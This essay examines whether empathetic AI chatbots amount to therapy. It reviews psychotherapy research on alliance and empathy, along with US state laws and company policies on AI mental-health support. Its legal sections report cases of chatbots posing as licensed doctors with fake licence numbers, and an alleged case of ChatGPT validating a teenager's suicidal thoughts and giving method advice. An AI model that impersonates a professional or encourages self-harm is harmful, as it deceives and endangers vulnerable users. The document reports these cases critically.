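# Can a conversational AI be warm without giving therapy? The working alliance and rules against simulated therapy

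## What psychotherapy research means by alliance, empathy and common factors

People often talk to chatbots built on large language models about grief, anxiety and loneliness. Lawmakers and AI companies have started to limit these chatbots, often by forbidding them to provide therapy. In August 2025 the governor of Illinois signed a ban on AI systems that provide direct mental health services. At about the same time, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 90 physicians on how ChatGPT should respond to people who show signs of mental distress. Axios' *Tech firms, states look to rein in AI chatbots' mental health advice* (2025) covers both announcements.

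Together, they create an odd requirement that a chatbot must not be a therapist but should respond to a distressed person with empathy. Psychotherapy researchers have repeatedly found that clients who feel understood by their therapist and work well with them tend to improve more. If the relationship is part of what helps, a warm and attentive chatbot may be doing some of what therapists do, whatever it is called.

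A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is built for many tasks. A therapy chatbot, such as Therabot or Woebot, is built and tested to treat or relieve a mental health problem. A companion chatbot is meant to act as a friend or partner. These categories describe what the makers intended, but people may use a chatbot for other purposes. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) has "AI companion chatbots" in its subtitle, but its summary warns about general-purpose chatbots that some people treat as therapists, though nobody designed or approved them for mental health support.

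### What counts as psychotherapy

Psychologists do not agree on a definition of psychotherapy. Plantade-Gipch, Van Broeck and colleagues (2020), in *Reflecting on Psychotherapy Practice for Psychologists*, attribute part of this disagreement to rival schools, some of which stress the active components of treatment and others the relationship. In 2017, Europe's psychologists' associations adopted a definition from the psychologist John Norcross. It defines psychotherapy as the "informed and intentional application of clinical methods and interpersonal stances", based on established psychological principles, to help people change in directions they themselves want. An interpersonal stance is a way of being with someone, so a deliberately warm manner falls under one of the definition's two components. The definition does not specify who must apply the methods and stances.

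Other definitions specify who provides the treatment. Rief, Asbrand and colleagues (2026), in *How to Define Psychological Therapy and Psychotherapy?*, propose four components: the tools, the assumed mechanisms, the people who receive treatment and the people who give it. Those who give it must have specific education and training, which the group says excludes chatbots unless a person guides the process. An older definition, in the American Mental Health Foundation's *Psychotherapies, Part 1*, requires a trained healer approved by society, in order to exclude relatives, friends and bartenders. The same chapter notes that a therapist, unlike a friend, makes no emotional demands on the patient, who need not guard their words for fear of hurting the therapist. Software arguably meets that condition better than people do, although the company behind it has commercial needs.

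If psychotherapy is defined partly by who provides it, a chatbot cannot give it on its own. That definition is sensible for Rief and colleagues' purpose, which is deciding what health systems pay for and who may practise. It does not settle whether talking to a chatbot affects a person in the same way as talking to a therapist.

### The working alliance

The term "working alliance" comes from psychoanalysis. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979), the psychologist Edward Bordin gave it the general form that most researchers now use. He described a collaboration between a person seeking change and a person offering to help bring it about. It has three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond.

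Goals are the changes the therapist and client are working toward. A psychoanalyst and patient may agree to look for how the patient has contributed to a lifetime of unhappiness, while a behaviour therapist and client may agree to change one specific habit. Circumstances outside therapy can prevent agreement. Bordin's example is a person too poor to eat properly, who has no use for a goal of changing himself.

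Tasks are what the therapist and client each do to reach their goals, such as saying whatever comes to mind or counting the times one failed to speak up. Bordin expected a task to work only if the therapist could link it vividly to the client's own sense of what was wrong. Bonds are the trust and attachment that the work needs. A therapist who hands over a form for a daily record builds a different kind of bond from one who shares their own feelings, but Bordin did not think either bond was necessarily stronger.

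A strong alliance requires more than liking one's therapist, since a client can be fond of a therapist and still think the exercises pointless. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes a conversation from the fifth session of a treatment for chronic worry, in which the client calls his thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks what exactly seems silly rather than insisting on the diary, and learns that the client is afraid of what an honest look at himself might lead to and unsure whether to discuss the diary with his wife. Flückiger and colleagues treat the alliance as a quality of the whole exchange. On this view, no single remark by a therapist can count as the alliance, and by the same reasoning neither can a chatbot's kind sentence.

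Bordin conjectured in 1979 that the strength of the alliance, rather than its kind, would turn out to be the major factor in the change that therapy achieves, though he conceded that there was little direct evidence for this. He also held that working alliances occur outside therapy, between student and teacher, between a community group and its leader and, with a slight extension, between child and parent. An alliance with a chatbot would therefore not by itself make the chatbot a therapist.

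Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire that Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989. Of the 105 articles that Flückiger and colleagues added in their latest search, 73 used an inventory based on its items. The full version has 36 statements, twelve for each of Bordin's three parts. *Therapeutic Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* gives "I feel my therapist appreciates me" as a bond item and "my therapist and I are working toward mutually agreed upon goals" as a goal item. In that study, clients rated each statement on a five-point scale from "never" to "always", for a total between 36 and 180. Therapists filled in a matching version about the client. Shorter forms with twelve items or fewer are common. According to CCMH's *Working Alliance Inventory* page, written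 for college counselling centres, no universal cutoff separates a good alliance from a poor one.

Researchers have adapted the questionnaire to other settings with small edits. *Attachment Style of Volunteer Counselors in Telephone Emergency Services Predicts Counseling Process* changed "patient" to "the caller". *The "good enough" facilitator* also removed a bond item because it had no relevance outside psychotherapy. Replacing "my therapist" with "the chatbot" is just as easy, but the answers are harder to interpret. The client version records the client's perceptions, so a user who agrees that a chatbot appreciates them is reporting only their own perception. With a human therapist, researchers can at least ask the therapist too.

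### Empathy as the client receives it

Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, described empathy as something in the therapist, who senses the client's private world as if it were their own, without ever losing the "as if". In *Empathy*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) use a more practical division by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard, who separated the empathy a therapist feels, the empathy an observer can hear on a recording, and the empathy a client receives.

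The three often differ, and the client's view seems to matter most. When Elliott and colleagues pooled studies of empathy and outcome, clients' ratings predicted improvement best, though only slightly better than observers' ratings. Measures of accuracy, which test whether the therapist can correctly guess how clients would describe themselves, predicted almost nothing. That contrast is tentative because only five results concerned accuracy, but it suggests that feeling understood is different from being understood accurately. A system with no inner life could in principle make someone feel understood. However, the clients in these studies were all rating people, so we can't tell from them how the finding applies to software.

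Empathy also differs from reflective listening, which means restating what a person has said and seems to feel, so that they can go further or correct it. Elliott and colleagues describe Mark, a 30-year-old waiter who wants a film career. He tells his therapist that he is in a panic and afraid of falling apart, and the therapist answers that it is "kind of like you don't even know yourself anymore". Mark picks up the phrase, says that he feels lost, and becomes calmer and more thoughtful over the next few minutes.

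Chatbots can easily imitate empathic reflections. But *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples of clients and found virtually no relation between the presence or number of reflections and how well therapy went. The studies counted reflections without regard to how well therapists made them, so the finding does not show that good ones are useless. Elliott and colleagues think that timing matters, and so does what the therapist does when the client says "no, not quite".

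### Common factors and specific techniques

Suppose a woman has avoided the underground since she had a panic attack there. Her therapist has her ride one stop, then three, then ten at rush hour, until the fear subsides. This is exposure, a specific technique, which means a procedure that belongs to a particular therapy and that produces the cure according to that therapy's theory. She also comes to expect that she will get better, because someone competent has told her so and explained why. That expectation is a common factor, since she could also have acquired it from a psychoanalyst who didn't use exposure.

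The idea that such shared elements might explain much of therapy's benefit goes back to Rosenzweig (1936), *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*. Rosenzweig argued that because therapists with contradictory theories could all point to cures, a cure could not prove the theory behind it, and its real cause might be something the therapist had not noticed. He suggested the release of pent-up feeling, the therapist's personality, and the steadying effect of any explanation the therapist held to consistently, whether or not it was true. His epigraph was the Dodo's ruling after the race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, that everybody has won and all must have prizes.

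The claim that all therapies work equally well is now called the "Dodo bird verdict". Rosenzweig only assumed equal success for the sake of exposition, and he called the assumption "not well-founded" because some treatments very likely suit some cases better than others. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019), in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, overstate what he wrote when they credit him with having observed comparable outcomes.

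The psychiatrist Jerome Frank turned the suggestion into a theory in *Persuasion and Healing* (1961). As Cuijpers and colleagues summarise it, every therapy offers a working relationship, a healing setting, a rationale that makes the treatment credible, and a structured procedure or ritual. The American Mental Health Foundation's chapter takes a similar view and adds that these shared elements should help people with very different complaints because most patients arrive demoralized, feeling incapable and without hope, and the elements restore their morale.

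The common factors include more than kindness. Frank's list includes a rationale and a procedure, and the most developed recent version, the contextual model of the psychologist Bruce Wampold, also includes specific techniques. In that model, techniques give the client something to believe in and prompt healthy actions, but they do not repair a particular defect. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* likewise treats the common factors as dependent on some credible technique. A chatbot that consoles and proposes nothing would then supply only part of what these accounts describe. Client-centred therapy complicates this conclusion, because warm, attentive listening is very nearly its whole method, and Bordin thought its tasks might never be stated outright.

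Nobody knows how much common and specific factors each contribute to improvement. Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that no common or specific factor has yet been shown to cause recovery. They also point out that the figures in a much-reproduced pie chart from 1992, which assigns 30 per cent of improvement to common factors and 15 per cent to specific ones, are rough impressions from the literature with no empirical basis.

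### Two ways to state the size of an effect

Studies in this field report most of their results as one of two numbers. The correlation, r, describes how closely two measurements go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose 200 clients rate their alliance in week four, a researcher measures their improvement at the end, and the correlation between the two is 0.30. Squaring 0.30 gives 0.09, so researchers say that the alliance "explains 9 per cent of the variance" in improvement. This means that if a researcher guesses each client's improvement from the alliance scores, instead of guessing the average for everyone, the sum of the squared errors is 9 per cent smaller. "Explains" does not imply that the alliance caused the improvement.

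The standardized difference, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average). For example, one group might take a course for insomnia while another waits. If the course group afterwards averages 12 points on a symptom scale and the waiting group 15, with a standard deviation of 6 in each, then d = (15 − 12) / 6 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took the course has milder symptoms than about 69 per cent of those who waited. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

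The formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²) converts between the two, so the invented correlation of 0.30 becomes a d of 0.63. The same data can look slight when reported as "9 per cent of the variance" and respectable when reported as "d = 0.63". Flückiger and colleagues report their alliance result both ways, as r = 0.28 and d = 0.58. A d calculated from a correlation also looks like a trial result, although nobody assigned clients to a good or bad alliance.

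### Three readings of a no-therapy rule

A no-therapy rule is any law, company policy or instruction that forbids an AI from providing therapy. It is aimed at simulated therapy, in which a chatbot acts towards a user as a therapist would, whether or not it calls this therapy. Suppose the woman who avoids the underground writes to a general-purpose chatbot late at night.

- On the role reading, the rule forbids the chatbot to pose as a therapist, so it may comfort and even advise her as long as it does not claim or imply that it is one.
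- On the method reading, the rule forbids therapy's procedures, so the chatbot may comfort her but may not set her a programme of one stop, then three, then ten.
- On the effect reading, the rule forbids the chatbot to have therapy's effects, so even plain comfort breaks it if the comfort relieves her fear in the way that therapy would have.

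## What the rules against AI therapy forbid and permit

Illinois's August 2025 ban is a good test of the three readings because it is short and defines most of its terms. It also contains a sentence that, read alone, seems to prohibit AI from comforting people.

### Two prohibitions in the Illinois act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* contains two prohibitions, and they bind different people.

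Under the first, no individual, corporation or other entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy or psychotherapy services to the public in Illinois, through AI or by any other means, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The act defines these as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

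The second applies to licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent for it to record or transcribe a session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, produce treatment plans that they have not reviewed, detect emotions or mental states, or take part in "therapeutic communication" with a client.

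The definition of that last phrase gives examples that include reflecting a client's thoughts and emotions, working with the client on therapeutic goals, and offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. These roughly correspond to reflective listening and to the goals and bond in Bordin's working alliance. But the definition covers only what happens in a clinical or professional setting and is intended to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern, and the prohibition that relies on it restricts only licensed professionals.

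So a psychologist in Chicago may not let a chatbot console a client between sessions. This clause does not apply to a software company with no clinicians, which can let its general-purpose chatbot console the same person that evening. There is a case for this difference, even though the psychologist is better placed to notice if something goes wrong. A client has good reason to take whatever comes through a psychologist's practice as part of the treatment, while someone using a general-purpose chatbot has less reason to.

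Summaries of the act tend to conflate its two prohibitions. Even *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a news release from the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which enforces the act, describes a law that stops "anyone" from using AI for therapeutic decision-making. *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026) presents the list of things a professional may not delegate to AI as a list of things an AI system may not do. The text of the act does not prohibit ChatGPT from detecting an Illinois user's mood, though a reader of these summaries could easily conclude that it does.

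The company with the general-purpose chatbot must still comply with the first prohibition. Avoiding the word "therapy" may not be enough, because the act forbids providing the service as well as advertising it. Suppose the woman who avoids the underground lives in Chicago and avoids the "L" instead. If the chatbot tells her that panic attacks are frightening and asks how her evening went, it would be hard to argue that the company is providing a service to treat her. If it sets her a programme of longer and longer rides and asks each night how far she got, the regulator could plausibly argue that the company is treating a phobia without a licence. Lopopolo takes the act to cover whatever speaks to a distressed person and "calls itself therapy". This is the role reading, and under it the company would not be breaking the act, but the verb "provide" supports the method reading.

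### The trouble with "improve"

One objection to the act is that its definition includes services provided to "improve" mental health. Taken literally, the ban on unlicensed services could then cover meditation apps and many journaling apps, which exist for that purpose, even though a journaling app may only prompt users to write about what went well that day.

The Illinois act's exemptions answer part of this objection. The act does not apply to religious counselling, peer support, or publicly available "self-help materials and educational resources" that do not purport to offer therapy. A recorded meditation easily fits the last exemption, and a journaling app with fixed prompts probably does too. A chatbot that composes a new reply to every message is harder to describe as "materials". The other two exemptions don't cover it, because under the act only people with lived experience of mental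 illness or recovery can provide peer support, and only clergy and other religious leaders can provide religious counselling.

"Improve" is also the closest that any of these laws comes to the effect reading. But the act refers to services provided *to* improve mental health, which describes a purpose. On the natural reading, a company does not break the law merely because its chatbot happens to leave someone calmer. The news release from the regulator, IDFPR, fits this interpretation, because it lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's benefits, alongside patient safety. Protecting jobs is a familiar aim for a licensing law but would be an odd one for a rule about how conversations affect people.

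### Nevada and the bans of 2026

Nevada acted two months before Illinois. According to Lopopolo, Assembly Bill 406 bars AI providers from offering Nevadans a chatbot built to deliver mental or behavioural health care, and from claiming or implying that a chatbot can deliver it. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation. The law also lets public school counsellors use AI to tidy up their notes, but they may not show it a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis.

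This is mainly a role reading, since it depends on what a company built its product to be and what it says about it. The ban clearly covers a therapy chatbot such as Therabot. It doesn't seem to cover a general-purpose chatbot unless its maker promotes it as care, even if thousands of Nevadans use it that way. The rule therefore most restricts the products that their makers designed, and may have tested, for mental health.

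*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada as of November 2026. The laws it counts as bans may differ considerably, however. Lopopolo mentions a Tennessee law that bars chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. If that is the law Ruder counts, a company might lawfully offer a chatbot in Tennessee that it could not offer in Illinois, as long as the chatbot did not pose as a licensed professional.

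Most proposed laws are milder. Lopopolo counted more than 70 chatbot bills introduced in 36 states in the first three months of 2026, most of which would only require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine.

### Utah and New York let the chatbot talk

Utah's HB 452, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2025, permits what Illinois forbids. According to Lopopolo, it covers chatbots built for the kind of private conversation a person would have with a licensed counsellor, where a reasonable user would believe the chatbot was offering therapy. It excludes scripted tools such as guided-meditation apps, so the worry about "improve" does not arise under the Utah law.

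Utah's law requires a chatbot within its scope to identify itself as AI before a user's first conversation, again after a week without one, and whenever the user asks. Its supplier must label advertisements, may not use what people type to choose which advertisements to show them, and may not sell their messages or health details. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. A supplier that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state's consumer-protection division gains a defence against claims that it practised therapy without a licence. This makes the law almost the reverse of a no-therapy rule, since it allows simulated therapy as long as the user knows that the therapist is simulated.

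New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers companion chatbots rather than therapy. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, operators must have a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts and must tell users that the companion is not human, both at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that. Operators must refer users who show signs of self-harm to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that doesn't comply, and the money goes to suicide prevention.

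New York's law doesn't regulate the content of ordinary comfort. It does require companion operators to have software look for signs of a person's mental state, a task that Illinois forbids licensed professionals to delegate to software. The two laws don't conflict, because they bind different people, but they rest on opposite judgements about what software should be trusted to notice. New York's requirement for reminders also rests on an assumption that they help, which is an empirical question.

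### California's vetoed ban

California came close to passing a ban. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 903 in January 2026, and the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) show how the bill changed. The original version repeated the Illinois formula almost word for word, barring anyone from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The final version instead prohibited "advertising or otherwise purporting to offer" psychotherapy through companion chatbots. For companies outside health care, the bill had moved from the method reading to the role reading.

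The definition had also narrowed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis written for a hearing on 1 July, defines psychotherapy services as those provided to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. This definition omits the word "improve", so it would not have covered a meditation app.

The analysis also describes a gap in the draft bill, which defined the "use of artificial intelligence" as help with administrative tasks and other support for a professional, and then restricted that use. Committee staff pointed out that this implied a clinic could hand psychotherapy over to an AI entirely, since doing so would fall outside the definition. The amended bill explicitly allowed anyone who provides or facilitates psychotherapy to use AI only for such support. Clinics would therefore have faced a method rule and chatbot companies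 mostly a role rule, roughly as in Illinois. A company that never claimed to offer psychotherapy could have argued that it neither provided nor facilitated any.

Two professional associations that co-sponsored the bill, for psychologists and for marriage and family therapists, named the products they had in mind, including Therabot, Wysa and TherapistGPT. The state's hospital and medical associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They argued that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI, and that a second ban would be redundant and might interfere with tools that direct patients to the right care. A ban also has a drawback where care is scarce, and *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office in favour of the bill, notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental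 health providers.

Despite the opposition, legislators approved the bill by 74 to 1 in the Assembly on 30 August and 40 to 0 in the Senate the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

California has three laws that bear on the question. AB 489, from 2025, is the purest example of the role reading in the country. According to Epstein Becker Green, it bars any term or phrase in an AI system's advertising or functioning that implies its care or advice comes from a licensed human professional, and it counts each use as a separate violation. A chatbot can take the woman through her fear of trains stop by stop without breaking this law, as long as it never implies that a licensed person is behind the advice.

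SB 243, also from 2025, resembles New York's law. Operators of companion chatbots must maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm, tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and every three hours remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Newsom signed the newest of the three laws, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, the same month California declined to ban AI therapy. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue the operator.

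### Pennsylvania's suit and the older laws

If the California hospitals and doctors are right that licensing law already covers AI, a state does not need a new statute. The Pennsylvania Department of State is testing a version of that argument in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May. The petition accuses Character Technologies, the company behind the role-play site Character.AI, of practising medicine without a licence.

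An investigator for the state opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot brought up depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number.

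The complaint covers both offering to assess someone for medication, which is part of what doctors do, and claiming a licence, which is part of how they present themselves. The central allegation is about presentation. Pennsylvania alleges that the company broke the law by letting a character talk to the public while it "holds itself out as a licensed medical doctor", which is the role reading again. A chatbot that carried out the same assessment while saying it was software would make a harder case. Pennsylvania has a practical advantage over anyone suing for damages, because its Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured anyone.

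By the end of July the case was behind schedule, and Lopopolo gave 1 September as Character.AI's deadline to respond. By then no court had ruled on whether a company practises medicine when its chatbot simulates medical practice.

Chatbots on several sites behave this way. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of popular companion and role-play chatbots. The reporter gave them lists of symptoms, and chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. In some cases the reporter had first written a description that would make the chatbot pose as a doctor. The test shows how readily these systems keep up a role that someone has given them, but not how often they mislead people who didn't ask for one.

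Texas has also relied on older law. In August 2025 its attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had deceptively marketed their chatbots as mental health tools.

Three private lawsuits summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show more clearly what a rule about a chatbot's role would and would not cover. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024, alleges that a Character.AI chatbot falsely told him it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of a Texas boy known as J.F. allege that a fictional psychologist on the same site told him it was as if his "entire childhood has been robbed from you", and that his conversations with chatbots made him violent towards them. A strict ban on posing as a therapist would cover both characters. J.F.'s case also shows that the form of a sentence guarantees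 little about its effect. The quoted line is phrased like an empathic reflection, but his parents allege that it inflamed him.

In the third case, ChatGPT is alleged to have validated the suicidal thoughts of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and given him advice on methods. On that account, ChatGPT did not pose as a therapist, it used no procedure found in any therapy, and its effect was the opposite of therapeutic. A no-therapy rule would not have covered what allegedly happened on any of the three readings.

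### What the companies' own rules say

Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its published protocol on suicide and self-harm that Claude is trained to respond to distress "with empathy and care" while referring people to professionals and encouraging them to talk to people they trust. In the next sentence, Anthropic says Claude is "not designed as a therapist" or as a substitute for clinical care. Elsewhere in the protocol, Anthropic states that Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses, therapy or treatment recommendations.

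On the role reading there is no contradiction, since a friend or a teacher can be empathetic without being a therapist. The protocol partly satisfies the method reading by excluding treatment recommendations, although it names no technique that Claude must avoid. It can't satisfy the effect reading. To justify having Claude stay supportive, Anthropic cites approaches to crisis intervention that aim to reduce isolation, help people regulate their emotions and make sure that they feel heard. Anthropic and therapists both want those effects. The protocol relies on people for the rest. When automated systems detect possible suicidal thoughts, the Claude.ai app shows a banner that directs the user to a crisis line.

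OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is more specific about what a good reply looks like. It describes work with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses. It also lists goals that OpenAI had made more explicit in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. These include respecting users' real-world relationships, not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and noticing indirect signs of suicide risk. None of these goals forbids therapy. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling" and guide them to friends, family or a professional when appropriate.

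Two of the sample replies in the post show this in practice. In one, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The reply takes his fear seriously and tells him that no outside force can take his thoughts. It then gives him a grounding exercise, to calm panic by turning his attention to his surroundings. He is to name five things he can see, four he can touch and three he can hear, breathe in for four seconds and out for six, and put his feet firmly on the floor, which it says "helps your brain shift from fear mode back into the present". Later it suggests a mental health professional, a trusted friend or a doctor, gives the number of a crisis line, and ends by asking what frightens him most.

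That goes beyond sympathy, because it contains a procedure and a rationale for it, two of the four elements that Jerome Frank thought every therapy shares. Whether it breaks a no-therapy rule on the method reading depends on whether the method is reserved for therapists. Therapists teach grounding and paced breathing, but both also appear in self-help leaflets, which few people would call therapy. Anyone enforcing a method rule has to decide which procedures belong to therapy and which anyone may pass on, and the Illinois act contains definitions but no such list.

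The other reply contains no technique. A user remarks that he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. In the model answer, the chatbot thanks him, says it is there to add to what people give him rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better. OpenAI presents this as a way to encourage human connection, one of several measures it has taken against emotional reliance. A therapist might ask the same question to learn what the user finds hard about other people, and a thoughtful friend might too. Under the role reading, the question itself breaks no rule. But if he answers honestly and the chatbot follows up with the same care, he will soon be discussing his relationships much as he would with a therapist.

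When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

None of these rules defines therapy by its effect. A company can control what its chatbot claims to be and, less reliably, which procedures it uses, but can't know in advance whom a kind reply will help.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids or requires | Reading |
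|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, general ban | Anyone serving the public | No therapy services unless a licensed professional conducts them | Method; role for advertising |
| Illinois, limits on delegation | Licensed professionals | No AI in therapeutic communication, which includes empathy | Method, at its widest |
| Nevada | AI providers and public schools | No chatbots built for mental health care, and no claims to provide it | Mainly role |
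| Utah | Suppliers of therapy-like chatbots | Disclosure, with limits on advertising and data | None; permits simulated therapy |
| New York | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and regular reminders | None |
| California, AB 489 | AI developers and deployers | No implying that a licensed person provides the care | Role |
| California, SB 903 (vetoed) | Providers of psychotherapy; anyone advertising it | AI for support tasks only; no purporting to offer therapy by companion chatbot | Method for clinics, role for chatbot companies |
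| Pennsylvania's suit | Character.AI | No posing as a licensed doctor | Role |
| Anthropic's protocol | Claude | No therapy, diagnosis or treatment recommendations; empathy in response to distress | Role, partly method |
| OpenAI's post | ChatGPT | Support, grounding and referral; no stated ban on therapy | None |

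## The view that a warm chatbot is therapeutic whatever it is called

California's AB 489 lets a chatbot spend an hour drawing out someone's grief as long as it claims no licence. If the hour helps, and helps for the same reasons that an hour with a therapist would have helped, the law seems to have kept out little more than a job title. In steps, the argument is:

1. Much of the benefit of psychotherapy comes from common factors, such as feeling understood and expecting to get better.
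2. A warm, reflective chatbot supplies some of these factors, or at least the perception of them, and the perception is enough.
3. So talking to such a chatbot produces part of therapy's benefit.
4. So a rule that permits a chatbot to be warm and forbids it to give therapy forbids only a name.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual premises, and evidence could refute either. Step 3 follows from them if the factors a chatbot supplies are among those that help. The argument depends on step 4, which infers what a rule prohibits from what a conversation does. Someone could accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth.

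### Rogers's six conditions

Carl Rogers made the boldest claim of this kind in 1957, when he argued that six conditions are necessary and sufficient for therapeutic change, whatever else the therapist does. Rogers (1959) restated them in *The Theory of Psychotherapy*. Two people are in contact. The client is vulnerable or anxious because of incongruence, a mismatch between their picture of themselves and what they experience. The therapist is congruent, or genuine. The therapist experiences unconditional positive regard for the client, an acceptance that doesn't depend on how the client behaves, and an empathic understanding of the client's point of view. The client perceives this regard and empathy, at least to a minimal degree.

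Rogers's list of conditions does not include a diagnosis, technique or licence. He also did not think the conditions were unique to therapy. He thought good friendships meet them for brief moments, until the friend's empathy or acceptance slips. A defender of the argument can point out that a chatbot stays patient at any hour and has no problems of its own to talk about.

Taken literally, though, Rogers's conditions exclude a chatbot. It is not a person, and nobody has shown that it experiences regard or empathy. Genuineness is the hardest condition to meet, because Rogers wanted therapists not to put on a front, and a system trained to produce caring sentences may feel none of the care it expresses.

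The usual reply starts from the last condition. A client cannot observe a therapist's regard and empathy directly, so they can help only through what the client perceives. This fits well with the finding by Elliott and colleagues that clients' own ratings of empathy are the best predictor of improvement. If software can produce the same perception in another way, the therapist's inner states were only a means of producing it.

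This works better for empathy than for genuineness. Rogers required the therapist to experience empathy as well as the client to perceive it, and he did not require the client to perceive genuineness at all. So he seems to have thought that genuineness matters even when the client doesn't notice it, perhaps because a therapist who is pretending will sooner or later give it away. A client who found out that a therapist had faked interest for a year would feel cheated, and the sessions might lose their value. But it helps the defender's case that people who confide in a chatbot usually know from the start that it is software, and many say it comforts them anyway.

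### Wampold's three routes, and what a chatbot supplies

In Bruce Wampold's contextual model, therapy requires more than it did for Rogers. *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?* (Wampold, 2015) describes three ways therapy helps, all of which depend on an initial bond of trust. Patients form that bond quickly, from the therapist's face and dress and even the diplomas on the wall, and more of them drop out after the first session than at any other point. A text chatbot has no face or diplomas, so any trust in it has to come from other things, such as its reputation or the quality of its first few replies.

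The first route is what Wampold calls the real relationship, in which therapist and patient are genuine with each other and each sees the other as they really are. This relationship is unusual because it is confidential and because a patient can admit to an affair, or to something shameful, without any risk that the therapist will break off contact. With a chatbot, there is almost no such risk. But a chatbot is less confidential, because the company behind a general-purpose chatbot does not owe its users a therapist's professional duty of secrecy.

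The definition itself is more of a problem for the argument, because it requires an accurate perception of the other party, so perceiving care is not enough if there is none. A user who feels that a chatbot worries about her is probably mistaken, and a more convincing imitation makes the mistake larger. The defender's best answer draws on Wampold's reason why the route is supposed to help, which is that human connection is good for people. He cites evidence that perceived loneliness raises the risk of death as much as smoking does, or more. If *perceived* loneliness does the damage, perceived company might undo some of it. Wampold's *Humanism as a Common Factor in Psychotherapy* traces what all therapies share to evolved human traits, among them connectedness and influencing one another through social means. That could be a reason to expect people to respond to anything that talks like a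 person, or to think that only another person will do.

The second route is expectation. Patients arrive with their own explanation of what is wrong, and it usually gives them no way to overcome the problem. Suppose the woman who avoids the underground believes that her heart is weak and that a crowded train will set it off. A therapist might tell her that she had been panicking, that panic rises and then passes, and that she misses a chance to find this out each time she avoids a train. Wampold calls this explanation adaptive because it gives her a means of coping. She starts to believe that she can do what is needed, and that belief is part of the benefit.

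General-purpose chatbots are good at explaining treatments. Wampold said in an interview that he has students practise until they can explain a treatment in three or four sentences, which a chatbot can do on request and in the user's own vocabulary. But the patient also has to believe the explanation. Wampold compares this to wine, which people find more pleasant when they think it cost more. The same explanation of panic could work less well when it comes from a free app than from a psychologist with a doctorate. A chatbot that offers only sympathy doesn't give the patient an explanation to believe.

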